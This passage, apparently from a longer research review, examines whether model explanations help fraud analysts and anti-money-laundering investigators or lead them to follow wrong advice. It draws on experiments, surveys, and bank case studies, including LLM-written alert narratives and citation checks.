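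A stand-in can match analysts' average results and still make different decisions on individual payments. Martin and colleagues tested how well the stand-in's output predicted whether an analyst would treat a payment as fraud. It scored between 0.68 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fraud model's own score predicted the analysts' decisions about equally well (0.70 to 0.73), so training a stand-in did not improve the predictions.

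The paper's appendix gives the number of payments for each combination of decisions. The totals below add up these counts across the three explainer arms, leaving out 43 escalated payments.

| Analyst's decision | Stand-in's prediction | Payments | Fraudulent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | Fraud | 88 | 66 |
| Approved | Fraud | 145 | 37 |
| Declined | Legitimate | 119 | 11 |
| Approved | Legitimate | 1,103 | 8 |

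Fraud made up 37 percent of the payments that only the stand-in suspected, but 11 percent of those that only the analyst suspected, which is below the 15 percent average for all payments. Declining a payment pays off for this merchant when the chance of fraud is above 21 percent. If payments were of equal size, the merchant would therefore have done better to follow the stand-in in both groups.

Across all the payments in these arms, including the escalated ones, the stand-in flagged 123 of 223 frauds and 130 legitimate payments. The analysts declined 71 frauds and 136 legitimate payments, and escalated 15 more frauds. These figures somewhat overstate the stand-in's performance, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings using the same payments they report results for. The stand-in had also learned from 1,000 payments with known outcomes, while the analysts got no feedback during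 the experiment.

Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the analysts had evidence of fraud on their screens that they did not use. The explanations did not help them find it. Feedback on their decisions might help more, or the merchant could retrain its model on recent payments from the review band.

### Hiding the rest of the payment

Martin and colleagues then removed the payment data and gave the stand-in only the score and the six-line explanation. Its PDR barely changed with TreeInterpreter, from 7.1 to 7.2 percent, but rose from 8.1 to 9.7 percent with SHAP and from 10.3 to 15.2 percent with LIME, which kept showing the same few features. The researchers suggest that analysts might save time by seeing only the explanation from SHAP or TreeInterpreter. This is optimistic for SHAP, because its 1.6-point increase, though not statistically significant, would raise losses by a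 fifth.

They also asked the three analysts from the payment experiment to rate, from 0 to 4, how important each feature was for various kinds of fraud and for legitimate payments. In fraud cases, the features in the explanations had average ratings between 2.05 and 2.21, with LIME's the lowest. For legitimate payments, the averages were only 1.2 to 1.3. The analysts explained that when nothing is wrong, all features are about equally important. Before approving the camera order, an analyst may want to see that the account, the device and the purchase history all look normal, and six lines aren't enough to show that. The researchers did not test the shorter screen with analysts.

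### Simulated habits

A simulated user doesn't get tired or start skipping explanations after a week of poor ones, as an analyst might. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave cognitive biases out of their simulation. Their method also doesn't measure reading time, so it could not have predicted that SHAP and TreeInterpreter would slow the analysts down.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) simulates fraud experts who rely on the model's score to different degrees. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset with simulated experts, avoids using a second machine-learning model as the expert because its predictions may match the first model's too often. Simulated experts are useful for testing how to distribute cases among reviewers. But they can't show how strongly real analysts would follow the score, because researchers choose in advance how strongly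 the simulated experts follow it.

More recent work uses language models as participants. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to compare explanations at a scale too large for a human study, and presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models reproduced classic experiments but gave unrealistically accurate answers. This would be a particular problem in a study of overreliance, because such a study has to count people's mistakes.

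Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe two ways to deal with such errors. Researchers can adjust prompts or retrain the model until its answers look human, or they can collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones statistically. Under explicit assumptions, the second approach gives valid estimates and can cost less than a study with people alone. A bank using it would still have to run part of the experiment with its own analysts.

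## Do explanations make people follow wrong advice?

Neither payment experiment showed analysts a recommendation to approve or decline, and neither reported their decisions separately for payments the model got right and payments it got wrong. The experiments therefore provide only weak evidence about overreliance.

In 2021, the three analysts agreed less often when they could see the score. This is weak evidence against simple anchoring, which should have pulled them toward the same number and made them agree more often. The comparison rests on about 25 shared payments per arm. In the repeat, the score predicted the analysts' decisions moderately well. The score may have influenced them, but they may also have noticed the same mismatched addresses that the model used.

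The repeat's data could help separate these two possibilities. In the data-only arm the analysts could not see the score, so if they declined high-scoring payments more often, they must have been responding to the same signs as the model. If the share of declined payments rose more steeply with the score once the analysts could see it, seeing the score probably influenced them. A still steeper rise with SHAP or LIME would suggest that explanations increased that influence, although the fixed order of the arms would leave some doubt.

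### How accuracy hides overreliance

Suppose a system recommends approving or declining each of 100 alerts, and 85 of its recommendations are right. Suppose also that analysts accept 95 percent of the right recommendations and 60 percent of the wrong ones when they see no explanation, but 98 percent and 80 percent when they see one.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 85 | 80.75 | 83.3 |
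| Wrong advice rejected, out of 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 86.75 | 86.3 |

Accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, too little for a fraud team to notice. But the analysts now catch only 3 of the system's 15 mistakes, down from 6, and catching those mistakes is a large part of why the team employs analysts.

The same drop in accuracy can lose or save money, depending on which mistakes explanations lead people to make. At the prices used in the repeat study, missing a $100 fraud costs $300 and blocking a good $100 order costs $80. If the wrong advice is always to approve a fraud and the additional right advice is to approve good customers, accepting three more pieces of wrong advice costs $900, while accepting more of the right advice saves about $200. If the wrong advice is always to block a good customer and the additional right advice is to decline frauds,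 the explanation costs $240 and saves $765.

To detect that drop in accuracy with 80 percent power, an experiment would need about 90,000 alerts per arm. Detecting the rise in accepted mistakes, from 60 to 80 percent, takes only about 80 pieces of wrong advice per arm, which some 525 alerts would supply. The repeat had 500 payments per arm, so it was almost large enough to detect a change of this size if it had included recommendations. (These calculations treat every decision as independent.)

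### Measures of reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on advice only when they should. Ten of them check whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, as in the example above. This measure is simple, but it doesn't show whether the advice changed the person's decision. An analyst who would have approved a fraudulent camera order without advice counts as overreliant if the system recommended approval.

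Ten more recent experiments have people decide before they see the advice and again afterwards, and look at the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. They then calculate two shares:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first decision was right and the advice wrong

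Someone who always follows the advice scores 100 percent on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone with good judgement scores high on both. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the advice will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice may change how they use it. Twenty of the 22 experiments did this, and 20 tested novices, so their results may not carry over to experienced analysts who see the score from the start.

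### How often people accept wrong advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analyses experimental data from 199 online workers. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75 percent of the time.

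In some conditions, participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. In others, the researchers added a "cognitive forcing function", a step meant to make people think for themselves. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another condition had no AI.

| Condition | Right ingredient, all questions (%) | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong (%) |
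|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 49 |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56 | 8 |
| Advice and explanation with a forcing step | 57 | 27 |

Advice helped overall because it was usually right. When it was wrong, people who were immediately shown the advice found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people who had no AI on the same questions. The people shown the advice copied the AI's mistake 64 percent of the time and made some other mistake in most of the remaining cases.

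The AI made its mistakes by failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, but apparently few people did.

The experiment can't tell us whether the explanations made matters worse, because no condition offered the advice without one.

### Does the explanation add to the problem?

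*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the missing comparison between AI advice with and without explanations. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The baseline group saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, much like a score-only arm, while other participants also saw an explanation.

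The researchers chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the average person. In most of the earlier studies they examined, the AI was considerably more accurate. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their accuracy, so an explanation can look helpful just by being persuasive. For the study of anaesthesiologists mentioned earlier, for example, Bansal and colleagues list scores of 0.66 for the doctors alone, 0.78 for the doctors with AI and 0.81 for the AI alone, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The doctors would have done best by adopting the AI's answers.

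When people and the AI were about equally accurate, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations produced no significant further gain. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, as in the invented example of 100 alerts.

The form of the explanation made some difference in a pilot study in which 150 people each judged 50 beer reviews. Some saw highlights only on words that supported the AI's answer, while others also saw words that counted against it highlighted in another colour. Reliance on wrong advice rose less with the two-sided highlights, perhaps because people were less likely to stop reading at the first highlighted sentence. But the one-sided highlights gave better results overall. The payment analysts' red and green lists were also two-sided, which may have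 made them less persuasive than a list of incriminating details.

The results of later experiments are less consistent. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant made predictions about 15 students and could change each prediction after seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants were right 65.5 percent of the time before seeing the suggestions and 72.3 percent afterwards. The AI was right about 73 percent of the time, so they would have done about as well by copying it.

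Participants who had the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one 34 percent of the time when it disagreed with them. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched 48 percent of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw how important each fact was, shown by highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text. Highlighting had no detectable effect on how often people switched, but bar charts and text made switching much more likely. The effect also depended on whether participants had used AI before.

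| Participants | Explanation | Switched when the AI was right (%) | Switched when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience | Text | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| AI experience | Text | 51.1 | 36.9 |
| AI experience | Bar chart | 53.0 | 59.0 |

When the AI's advice came with a written explanation, people new to AI followed it about three times out of four, almost regardless of whether it was right. Experienced users shown bar charts followed the advice slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. But these groups were small, and the researchers looked for these patterns after their original plan had failed. They also tested bar charts and text later than the other two conditions, after replacing the simulated AI with a real model. That change may account for part of the difference.

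Participants often hardly looked at the explanations, spending less than five seconds on the explanation step in 45 percent of cases. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation to check whether participants were reading, and 87 percent missed it. That explanation came with an easy case where the AI's answer matched every participant's own, and people generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their answer. A payment analyst who already intends to approve an order may skim a list of reassuring green lines in the same way.

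In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and about half of them saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one for 1 of the 12 cars, and corrected a mistake of their own for 0.6.

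People who found the AI more transparent trusted it more, held it more responsible for the outcome and followed more of its wrong advice. The researchers conclude that the transparency that explanations create can increase overreliance. But they randomized only whether people saw SHAP explanations, and they measured perceived transparency with a questionnaire after the task, so participants who had followed the AI a lot may have rated it as more transparent because they had followed it.

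The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is much less striking. The published correlation between seeing SHAP and following wrong advice is 0.105, or about 0.3 extra wrong switches over 12 cars. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 fewer to 0.7 more, so the result is compatible with no effect.

Studies have firmly established that people follow a good deal of wrong advice. There is weaker evidence that they follow more of it when shown a list of feature contributions like the payment analysts'. The best support comes from Bansal and colleagues, but their result is for highlighted words and written arguments. Raees and Papangelis, citing two studies, list feature-contribution explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

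### Experts doing their own work

Nearly all of these participants were new to the task and faced no consequences for mistakes. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that this explains much of the overreliance. They count nine studies that found automation bias, the habit of trusting a system over one's own judgement, and four that did not.

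Five of the studies that found it used online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training but gave them tasks that weren't part of their work. Three had experts do something that matched their real job, and these found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four studies that found no bias also had experts doing realistic work. (The counts don't quite add up, since the groups with bias total ten and the list of nine includes one study twice.)

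This is reassuring for fraud teams, but the pattern comes from about a dozen studies that differed in many other ways. Experts know more, care more about the result and may face different kinds of cases, and we can't tell from the survey which of these protects them. The cause matters because an analyst keeps her knowledge when the model or screen changes, but she may lose motivation if she goes a month without being told which of her decisions were wrong.

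Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely on AI more when a case is uncertain, meaning it has no extreme values or has conflicting evidence. When a case is clear, they may not look at the recommendation. The review band consists of uncertain cases by design, so analysts see the kind of case where overreliance is most likely, even if their experience makes them less prone to it.

Auditors are among the closest professions to fraud analysts, since they also examine financial records and have to answer for their conclusions. One worry about auditors is that they trust AI too little. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, cite experiments by Commerford and colleagues in which auditors were averse to advice from an AI. They point out that a safeguard against overreliance could then make things worse by encouraging auditors to reject sound advice as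 well. A bank that designs its screens to make investigators less trusting might likewise be addressing a problem its investigators don't have.

Long experiments may also cause overreliance. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, noted that participants commonly work through 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row and may get tired and careless. They had 47 people match each of 50 short biographies to one of five occupations, with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw LIME explanations. About half did all 50 in one sitting, while the rest received them in sets of five, at least an hour apart.

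On average, explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. In three of the four groups, participants accepted more of the AI's mistakes as they worked, with overreliance rising by about 1.5 percentage points every five biographies. Those who did everything in one sitting accepted just under half of the mistakes at the start and about 60 percent at the end, while their time per biography fell from around 24 seconds to around 10. In the group with breaks and explanations, the share rose from about 58 to about 71 percent. Overreliance fell slightly in the group with breaks and no explanations, but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance. Breaks had no clear benefit, perhaps because participants found the repeated sessions annoying.

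Zhang and colleagues raised the question because many real decisions don't resemble a long series of tasks, but payment review does. An analyst may review hundreds of similar orders in a week, most of them legitimate. If repetition makes people careless, the laboratory results could understate the problem for analysts. The approval rate rose steadily in the second payment experiment, which is consistent with carelessness from repetition but could have other causes.

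### Deciding before seeing the advice

With the forcing steps, people in the meal experiment copied 48 percent of the AI's mistakes, down from 64 percent without them (p = 0.003). The researchers found no significant differences among deciding first, clicking for the advice and waiting for it, so the experiment doesn't show which step a fraud team should choose. These figures cover only the choice of which ingredient to remove. When the researchers counted only people who copied the AI's whole answer, including the replacement ingredient, the difference was 30 percent against 26 and not significant.

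However, the forcing steps lowered accuracy when the advice was good. Judging from the published averages, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time when they saw good advice immediately, and about 67 percent with a forcing step. Because good advice was three times as common as bad, this loss cancelled most of the gain on bad advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants also liked the forcing steps less, according to Spillner and colleagues' account of the experiment.

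People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can become reluctant to change their answer. In the dropout experiment, participants who took longer over their first answer were less likely to change it. When the first answer was wrong and the AI suggested the right one, participants kept the wrong answer about half the time. Huang and colleagues propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing a model's, but warn that a mistaken first estimate can also become an anchor. They have not yet tested their proposal on accountants' decisions.

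For a payment queue, the simplest version would hide the score until the analyst has chosen, then show it only if the model disagrees. In the simulation based on the second payment experiment, the stand-in and the analysts disagreed on 18 percent of payments. Participants in the dropout experiment spent an average of 13 seconds reconsidering. If analysts spent that long on each disagreement, the second look would add roughly 2 to 3 seconds per payment, averaged across the whole queue.

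But showing the score saved analysts about 6 seconds of their own time per payment and cut escalations by more than half, and hiding it at first would lose both benefits. With the second look added, the average payment would take about 46 seconds, a fifth longer than with the score on screen throughout. Revealing the score whenever an analyst was about to escalate might prevent some of the extra escalations. This would be worth testing where mistakes are expensive, such as on large orders, before applying it to every $20 payment.

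An investigator who spends 20 minutes or more on a laundering alert could record a first opinion at little extra cost.

### Delays, buttons and partial explanations

A 30-second delay before the score appears may slow an analyst less than expected, even though a whole decision takes 38 seconds, because she can read the addresses, device details and order history in the meantime. Participants in the meal experiment had only a photograph to look at. If the score appeared after 15 or 20 seconds, she could form a first impression of most payments without waiting for it. On the easiest ones, she would either lose time or decide without the score. The meal experiment tested only a 30-second delay, so it doesn't show that a shorter one works equally well.

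Showing explanations on demand adds the least time. SHAP and TreeInterpreter added about 10 seconds of analyst time per payment when they were always shown. If an analyst opened them for one payment in five, the average would be about 2 seconds. She would presumably open them when the score surprised her, which is also when participants in the dropout experiment spent more time on the AI's suggestion.

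Putting only the explanation behind a button is a weaker measure than the on-demand condition in the meal experiment, where the button hid the advice as well. An analyst who can still see the score can defer to it without opening the explanation. The button would therefore mostly save time, and whether it would reduce overreliance is unknown.

Partial explanations leave some of the reasoning to the reader. Raees and Papangelis connect them with research on encouraging people to reflect, and include methods that require mental effort among those with a positive influence. The payment analysts' lists were partial only in that they left out most of the model's features. The analysts did not have to complete an argument, and it is hard to see how they could at one payment a minute.

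Bansal and colleagues also tested adaptive explanations, which gave reasons only for the AI's answer when it was confident and added reasons for the alternative when it was unsure. There were signs that people's agreement with the AI moved in the right direction, but they were not significantly more accurate than with the other kinds of explanation. In the review band the model is nearly always unsure, so an adaptive display would show both sides on almost every payment, as the red and green lists already do.

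### Making mistakes cheap to catch

People weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain by checking. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when getting the answer right was worth more to them. So an explanation that makes a mistake quick to find might reduce overreliance, even if a longer and more complete one would not.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did not test explanations, but it suggests how much the kind of mistake affects whether people catch it. Its 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. They caught 82 percent of misspelled numbers and about 77 percent of numbers from the wrong row or column, both of which they could find by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught 31 percent of mistakes that involved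 the rules for what counts as an emission.

An analyst can easily check much of the information in a feature attribution. She can confirm in a few seconds that the billing and shipping addresses differ, but that doesn't tell her whether the model has drawn the right conclusion from the mismatch. Confirming it might even make her trust the score more. Checking would work better for catching errors in the data, such as a foreign location that really belongs to the customer's mobile network.

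Pointing to the relevant field on the page could at least make the check faster than a chart or text would. In the dropout experiment, people took about twice as long as with no explanation when facts were highlighted in the table they were already reading, three times as long with a bar chart, and four times as long with text. The payment analysts had suggested using explanations to rearrange the page.

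Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Half of their participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct number. The extra step made people accept more wrong suggestions, but it also made them reject fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent against 66). That gap disappeared in the fuller statistical model. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect.

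Fraud and laundering systems often make one answer take more work than the other. If analysts must type a reason to decline an order but can approve it with one click, tired analysts have a reason to approve. Asking for the same short note in both cases, or in neither, would remove that incentive without slowing every decision. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that analysts would then catch more fraud but also wrongly block more customers. This merchant might accept that trade-off, because a missed fraud costs it almost four times as much as a blocked sale of the same size.

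People who were sceptical of AI also did better in the emissions task, because they let fewer mistakes through. The study did not make anyone sceptical, so warning analysts about the model may not have the same effect. The result still gives managers a reason to check which analysts accept nearly every suggestion.

A fraud team could find that out, and test any of these changes, by adding old payments with known outcomes to the ordinary queue. Each payment would need a recommendation from the model, or a fixed score cutoff that counts as one. About 80 payments that the model got wrong would be enough for each version of the screen. This assumes that the difference is as large as in the example of 100 alerts and that the analysts don't know which payments are part of the test.

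## Laundering investigators and written case narratives

A fraud team can test its analysts on old payments because chargebacks eventually reveal much of the fraud that analysts approved. A bank that tested its investigators on old laundering alerts could usually compare their decisions only with those of earlier investigators. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) cites estimates that about 5 percent of alert investigations lead to a report and that law enforcement investigates about 10 percent of reports. If both are right, only about one in 200 investigated alerts leads to a law enforcement investigation.

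### Agreement with past decisions

In a laundering study, "accuracy" tends to mean agreement with earlier investigators' decisions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts involve laundering, and earlier investigators reported 60 alerts, 35 of them correctly. A new investigator who reported exactly the 50 laundering cases would disagree with the old decisions on 40 alerts. Against those decisions, her recall would be 58 percent and her precision 70 percent. A colleague who repeated every old decision would score 100 percent on both, although she would miss 15 laundering cases and report 25 innocent customers.

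A model trained on past reports learns the habits of the people who filed them. If an explanation persuades investigators to follow that model, their decisions will move closer to past practice. When a study scores those decisions against past reports, measured accuracy will rise whether or not the investigators catch more laundering.

Past reports are a poor measure of whether investigators' judgement has improved, though, as Gerlings and Constantiou suggest, they can still be a reasonable target for a model that predicts which alerts investigators will report.

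Synthetic data are one way to get cases with known answers. AMLSim, a simulator that several research groups use, generates bank transactions with laundering patterns planted in them. But an investigator would be looking for patterns that programmers had thought of, and she couldn't look up the customers in the news because they wouldn't be real.

Laundering cases also take longer to review, so experiments on them take more time. The second payment experiment would have needed about 380 frauds per arm to detect a ten-point fall in recall, and comparing one explainer with the score alone would have taken analysts about 60 hours in total. The same comparison on laundering cases would need about 900 cases per arm and 600 hours if investigators report 42 percent of cases and spend 20 minutes on each, as FinCEN assumed. At the Bank Policy Institute's estimate of 21 hours per report, it would take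 eight people about a year.

Banks are also reluctant to let researchers see the data, which are confidential and could help criminals avoid detection. Gerlings and Constantiou write that researchers have tended to study credit card fraud instead. That may be one reason the best experiments on explanations involve payments.

### Ten people in Utrecht, 52 in Georgia

In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Enhancing Decision-Making in Anti-Money Laundering with Explainable AI (XAI) Visualization*, Nguyen (2025) tested a visual tool for anti-money-laundering work on ten people. It is unclear from the abstract whether any of them were investigators. The participants had to write labelling functions, which are short rules for marking data automatically. For example, a rule might mark an account as suspicious if it receives five cash deposits of just under $10,000 in a month. In a method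 called weak supervision, a program combines many such rough rules to label the data used to train a model.

Chatzimparmpas and Dimara (2024), also at Utrecht, had proposed a similar system. Ideally, each criterion an investigator uses would match one labelling function, so she could recognise her own reasoning in the model.

In Nguyen's study, two groups wrote the rules using synthetic laundering data, one with help from a language model and one without. Nguyen timed the participants, measured how well they did, gave them a standard usability questionnaire, and interviewed them. The group with AI help finished faster and gave the tool a higher average usability score. The abstract gives no figures for either difference and mentions no gain in the quality of the rules.

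A study of ten people can reveal problems with a tool, but it can't reliably show how much time the tool saves. If each group had five members, there would be 25 possible pairs of one person with AI help and one without. A standard rank test would find a significant difference in speed only if the person with AI help was faster in at least 23 of those pairs. One unusually quick person in the group without AI help could prevent that.

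In interviews, participants who were unsure how to write a rule wanted to know more about why the AI had suggested its version. Some found the AI's rules too simple once they understood the task better. This suggests that explanations might matter most to beginners, but the study did not compare people who saw the AI's reasons with people who did not. Participants also wrote rules for many accounts, while an investigator has to decide about one customer.

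A larger experiment, reported in Bagashvili's (2025) master's dissertation, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested a language-model assistant with 52 employees of a bank in Georgia who do anti-money-laundering work every day. The four tasks were to review a contract in Slovak, summarise a company from a Russian document, search for bad news about a company, and check the background of someone who wanted to open an account. According to the methods chapter, each employee did two tasks with the assistant and two without it, and half the employees used it for the two tasks that the other half did without it.

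| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task (minutes) | 13.8 | 28.5 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 83.9 | 78.3 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.23 | 3.20 |

The time saving is large and plausible, since language models translate and summarise quickly. The gain in accuracy is less certain because the statistical tests treat 104 pairs of results as independent, although they come from 52 people. If each person's two results were closely correlated, the gain would no longer be significant at the 5 percent level.

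The dissertation is also inconsistent about its design. Its abstract describes two separate groups and five tasks, and its timetable lists an AI group in October and a non-AI group in November. If the timetable is correct, no participant worked both with and without the assistant, and statistical tests that compare each person's results under the two conditions would not suit the data.

Even if the results hold, they don't concern explanations, because no participant reviewed an alert or saw a model's score. But Bagashvili did avoid the problem of missing ground truth by choosing tasks whose answers a supervisor could check without knowing whether the customer was a launderer, such as finding out what a Slovak contract says.

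### What investigators say about scores

Gerlings and Constantiou conducted 23 interviews in 2020 and 2021 with investigators, managers, developers and others at a European bank. The bank's rules raised the alerts, and a random forest model then scored some of them from 1 to 100. The bank tried two ways of using the scores. In one, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts itself, which cut investigators' workload by about 20 percent. In the other, investigators decided every alert but could see whether the model rated it high, medium or low risk.

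One investigator said of the rating, "This influences me quite a bit." Another thought a low score might help some colleagues decide but could also bias them toward closing the alert. A manager who planned the investigators' work worried that they would waste time trying to work out where a high score came from if no reasons were given.

Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that the bank should consider either hiding the score from investigators or explaining it better, perhaps with LIME. They suggest that an explanation people can relate to their work may reduce bias. The interviews give good reasons to test both options, but they don't show that either would work. An investigator who says a score influences her can't easily tell how much it changes her decisions. If the score is good, she may also be right to let it influence her. The experiments on following wrong advice also give little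 reason to expect an explanation to reduce the influence of a bad score.

One investigator in the interviews wanted a full picture of the customer, including where the person lived and which shops they used, and thought the model probably used only transactions. A feature attribution can't fill that gap, because it describes only the information the model received. For example, if the model's data didn't include the customer's recent sale of a car, the attribution won't mention it.

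Cirqueira, Nedbal and colleagues (2020), in *Scenario-Based Requirements Elicitation for User-Centric Explainable AI*, used scenarios of fraud review to find out in more detail what explanations bank fraud experts needed. In a follow-up, *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica grouped 13 of the experts' tasks into seven requirements. The experts needed to know how confident the model was and where it tended to fail. They needed similar and dissimilar cases for comparison, a way to explore the data, and the relationships between facts. They also needed to see the overall importance of each fact, the steps in the model's reasoning, and each fact's effect on a particular decision.

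The lists in the payment experiments mainly covered the last of these, and included no similar cases or record of past mistakes. A list of contributions might therefore fail to help because it gives information analysts seldom ask for. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it still consists of what people say they need.

Cirqueira and colleagues evaluated their design principles by interviewing three bank fraud experts and running a simulation on real transaction data, and concluded that the principles were useful for designing such systems. They did not measure whether experts made better decisions with a system built on them, and their cases involved payment fraud rather than laundering. In their literature review, they also write that SHAP explanations had a positive effect on decisions about fraud alerts in an earlier study, apparently the one by Weerts and colleagues, but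 the students' accuracy in that study did not measurably improve.

The Rabobank test of similar past alerts also recorded only opinions. *Position Paper* (2026), a workshop paper on financial crime, argues that designers should fit explanations to each group's work, but it proposes research and reports no experiment. There is still no study that builds what investigators ask for and then compares their decisions with and without it.

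### Turning feature contributions into sentences

Investigators who find a chart of SHAP values hard to read might prefer a written explanation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system that produces these explanations at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The system is used to detect money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A model built from decision trees uses 280 features to score each customer, and TreeSHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to the score. A language model then turns the ten largest contributions into a plain-language description of the "red flags".

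In one narrative, the analyst reads that a customer received money from 97 parties in 180 days and sent money to nine countries. This is much easier to understand than a column of feature names and decimals. An earlier version of the system showed charts of the features' contributions, and analysts complained that the charts took too long to interpret.

The researchers tested three language models on 20 alerts. Evaluators rated each narrative from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The model the bank chose scored 4.20 for factual accuracy, 3.50 for whether the red flags matched a known pattern of mule activity, 2.90 for completeness, and 3.35 for whether an analyst could use the text in their own write-up. Across the three models, the most common errors were exaggerated SHAP values, sometimes ten times too large, and misreadings of the ratio between incoming and outgoing money.

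All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules. The test therefore can't show what the narratives are like when the customer is innocent, which is when a persuasive story could do the most harm. This is more of a concern because the language model was told to find suspicious patterns that explain the score and was not asked for an innocent explanation. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people relied more on wrong advice when they saw only the evidence that supported it.

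One published example shows how easily a narrative can make a neutral fact look suspicious. It states that "the entity" has existed for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be using established accounts for illicit purposes. But the most influential feature in the bank's model is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the 32 years may simply be the customer's age. The analyst confirmed that the customer was a mule, so the decision may well have been right, but the sentence would sound equally plausible about an innocent 32-year-old.

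Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. In feedback sessions, they said the narratives made alerts easier to assess and drew attention to warning signs they did not normally monitor. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which more than 90 percent of non-experts found such narratives convincing. Zhang's team did not compare the analysts' speed or decisions with and without the narratives.

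### 89 percent against 61 percent

The bank's main result is a rise in yield, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm as money mules, from 61 percent under its old rules to 89 percent with the new system. The number of alerts also rose, from 211 to 302 a month. Multiplying yield by the number of alerts suggests that analysts confirmed about 269 mules a month with the new system, up from about 129.

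That could be a real achievement, but it is almost no evidence about whether explanations help, because the bank both replaced its rules with a new model and added the narratives. The new model selected different customers for review, and analysts would probably have confirmed more of them even if the screen had shown only a name and a score. To measure the narratives' effect, the bank would have to take alerts from the same model and randomly show half of them without a narrative.

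Yield doesn't measure the model's accuracy alone either, because the analysts who confirmed the alerts could see the narratives. If the narratives led them to confirm alerts on 15 innocent customers out of 302, yield would rise by five percentage points and the system would look better because of those errors. The researchers acknowledge that narratives may influence analysts' judgement. Confirmed cases are also added to the data used to retrain the model, so it could be trained on mistakes that its own explanations had encouraged.

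The bank could check its analysts' decisions against outside evidence, because part of its training data comes from police orders to seize customers' funds. It could count how many customers in each group later became the subject of such an order. The count would be incomplete, since police act late and miss many mules. But delays and omissions should affect both groups about equally if the bank assigned alerts to the groups at random and did not let the analysts' decisions determine which customers the police investigated.

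### Valid citations and wrong verdicts

Narratives can contain invented facts, and software can catch some of them. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) had a language model recommend whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert. The model had to cite numbered pieces of evidence from the transactions, the customer's file, bank policy and similar cases. It also had to list contradicting or missing evidence separately, which the OCBC narratives don't do. A program rejected any answer that cited nonexistent evidence or gave an amount that did not match the records.

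A further check tested whether the cited evidence affected the recommendation. The system removed an important item and ran the language model again. If the recommendation depended on that item, the new answer should change accordingly and stop citing it.

| | Language model alone | With evidence retrieval | With both kinds of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that refer to real evidence (%) | 62 | 96 | 98 |
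| Sentences that the cited evidence supports (%) | 54 | 83 | 88 |
| Responded properly when evidence was removed (%) | 39 | 57 | 76 |
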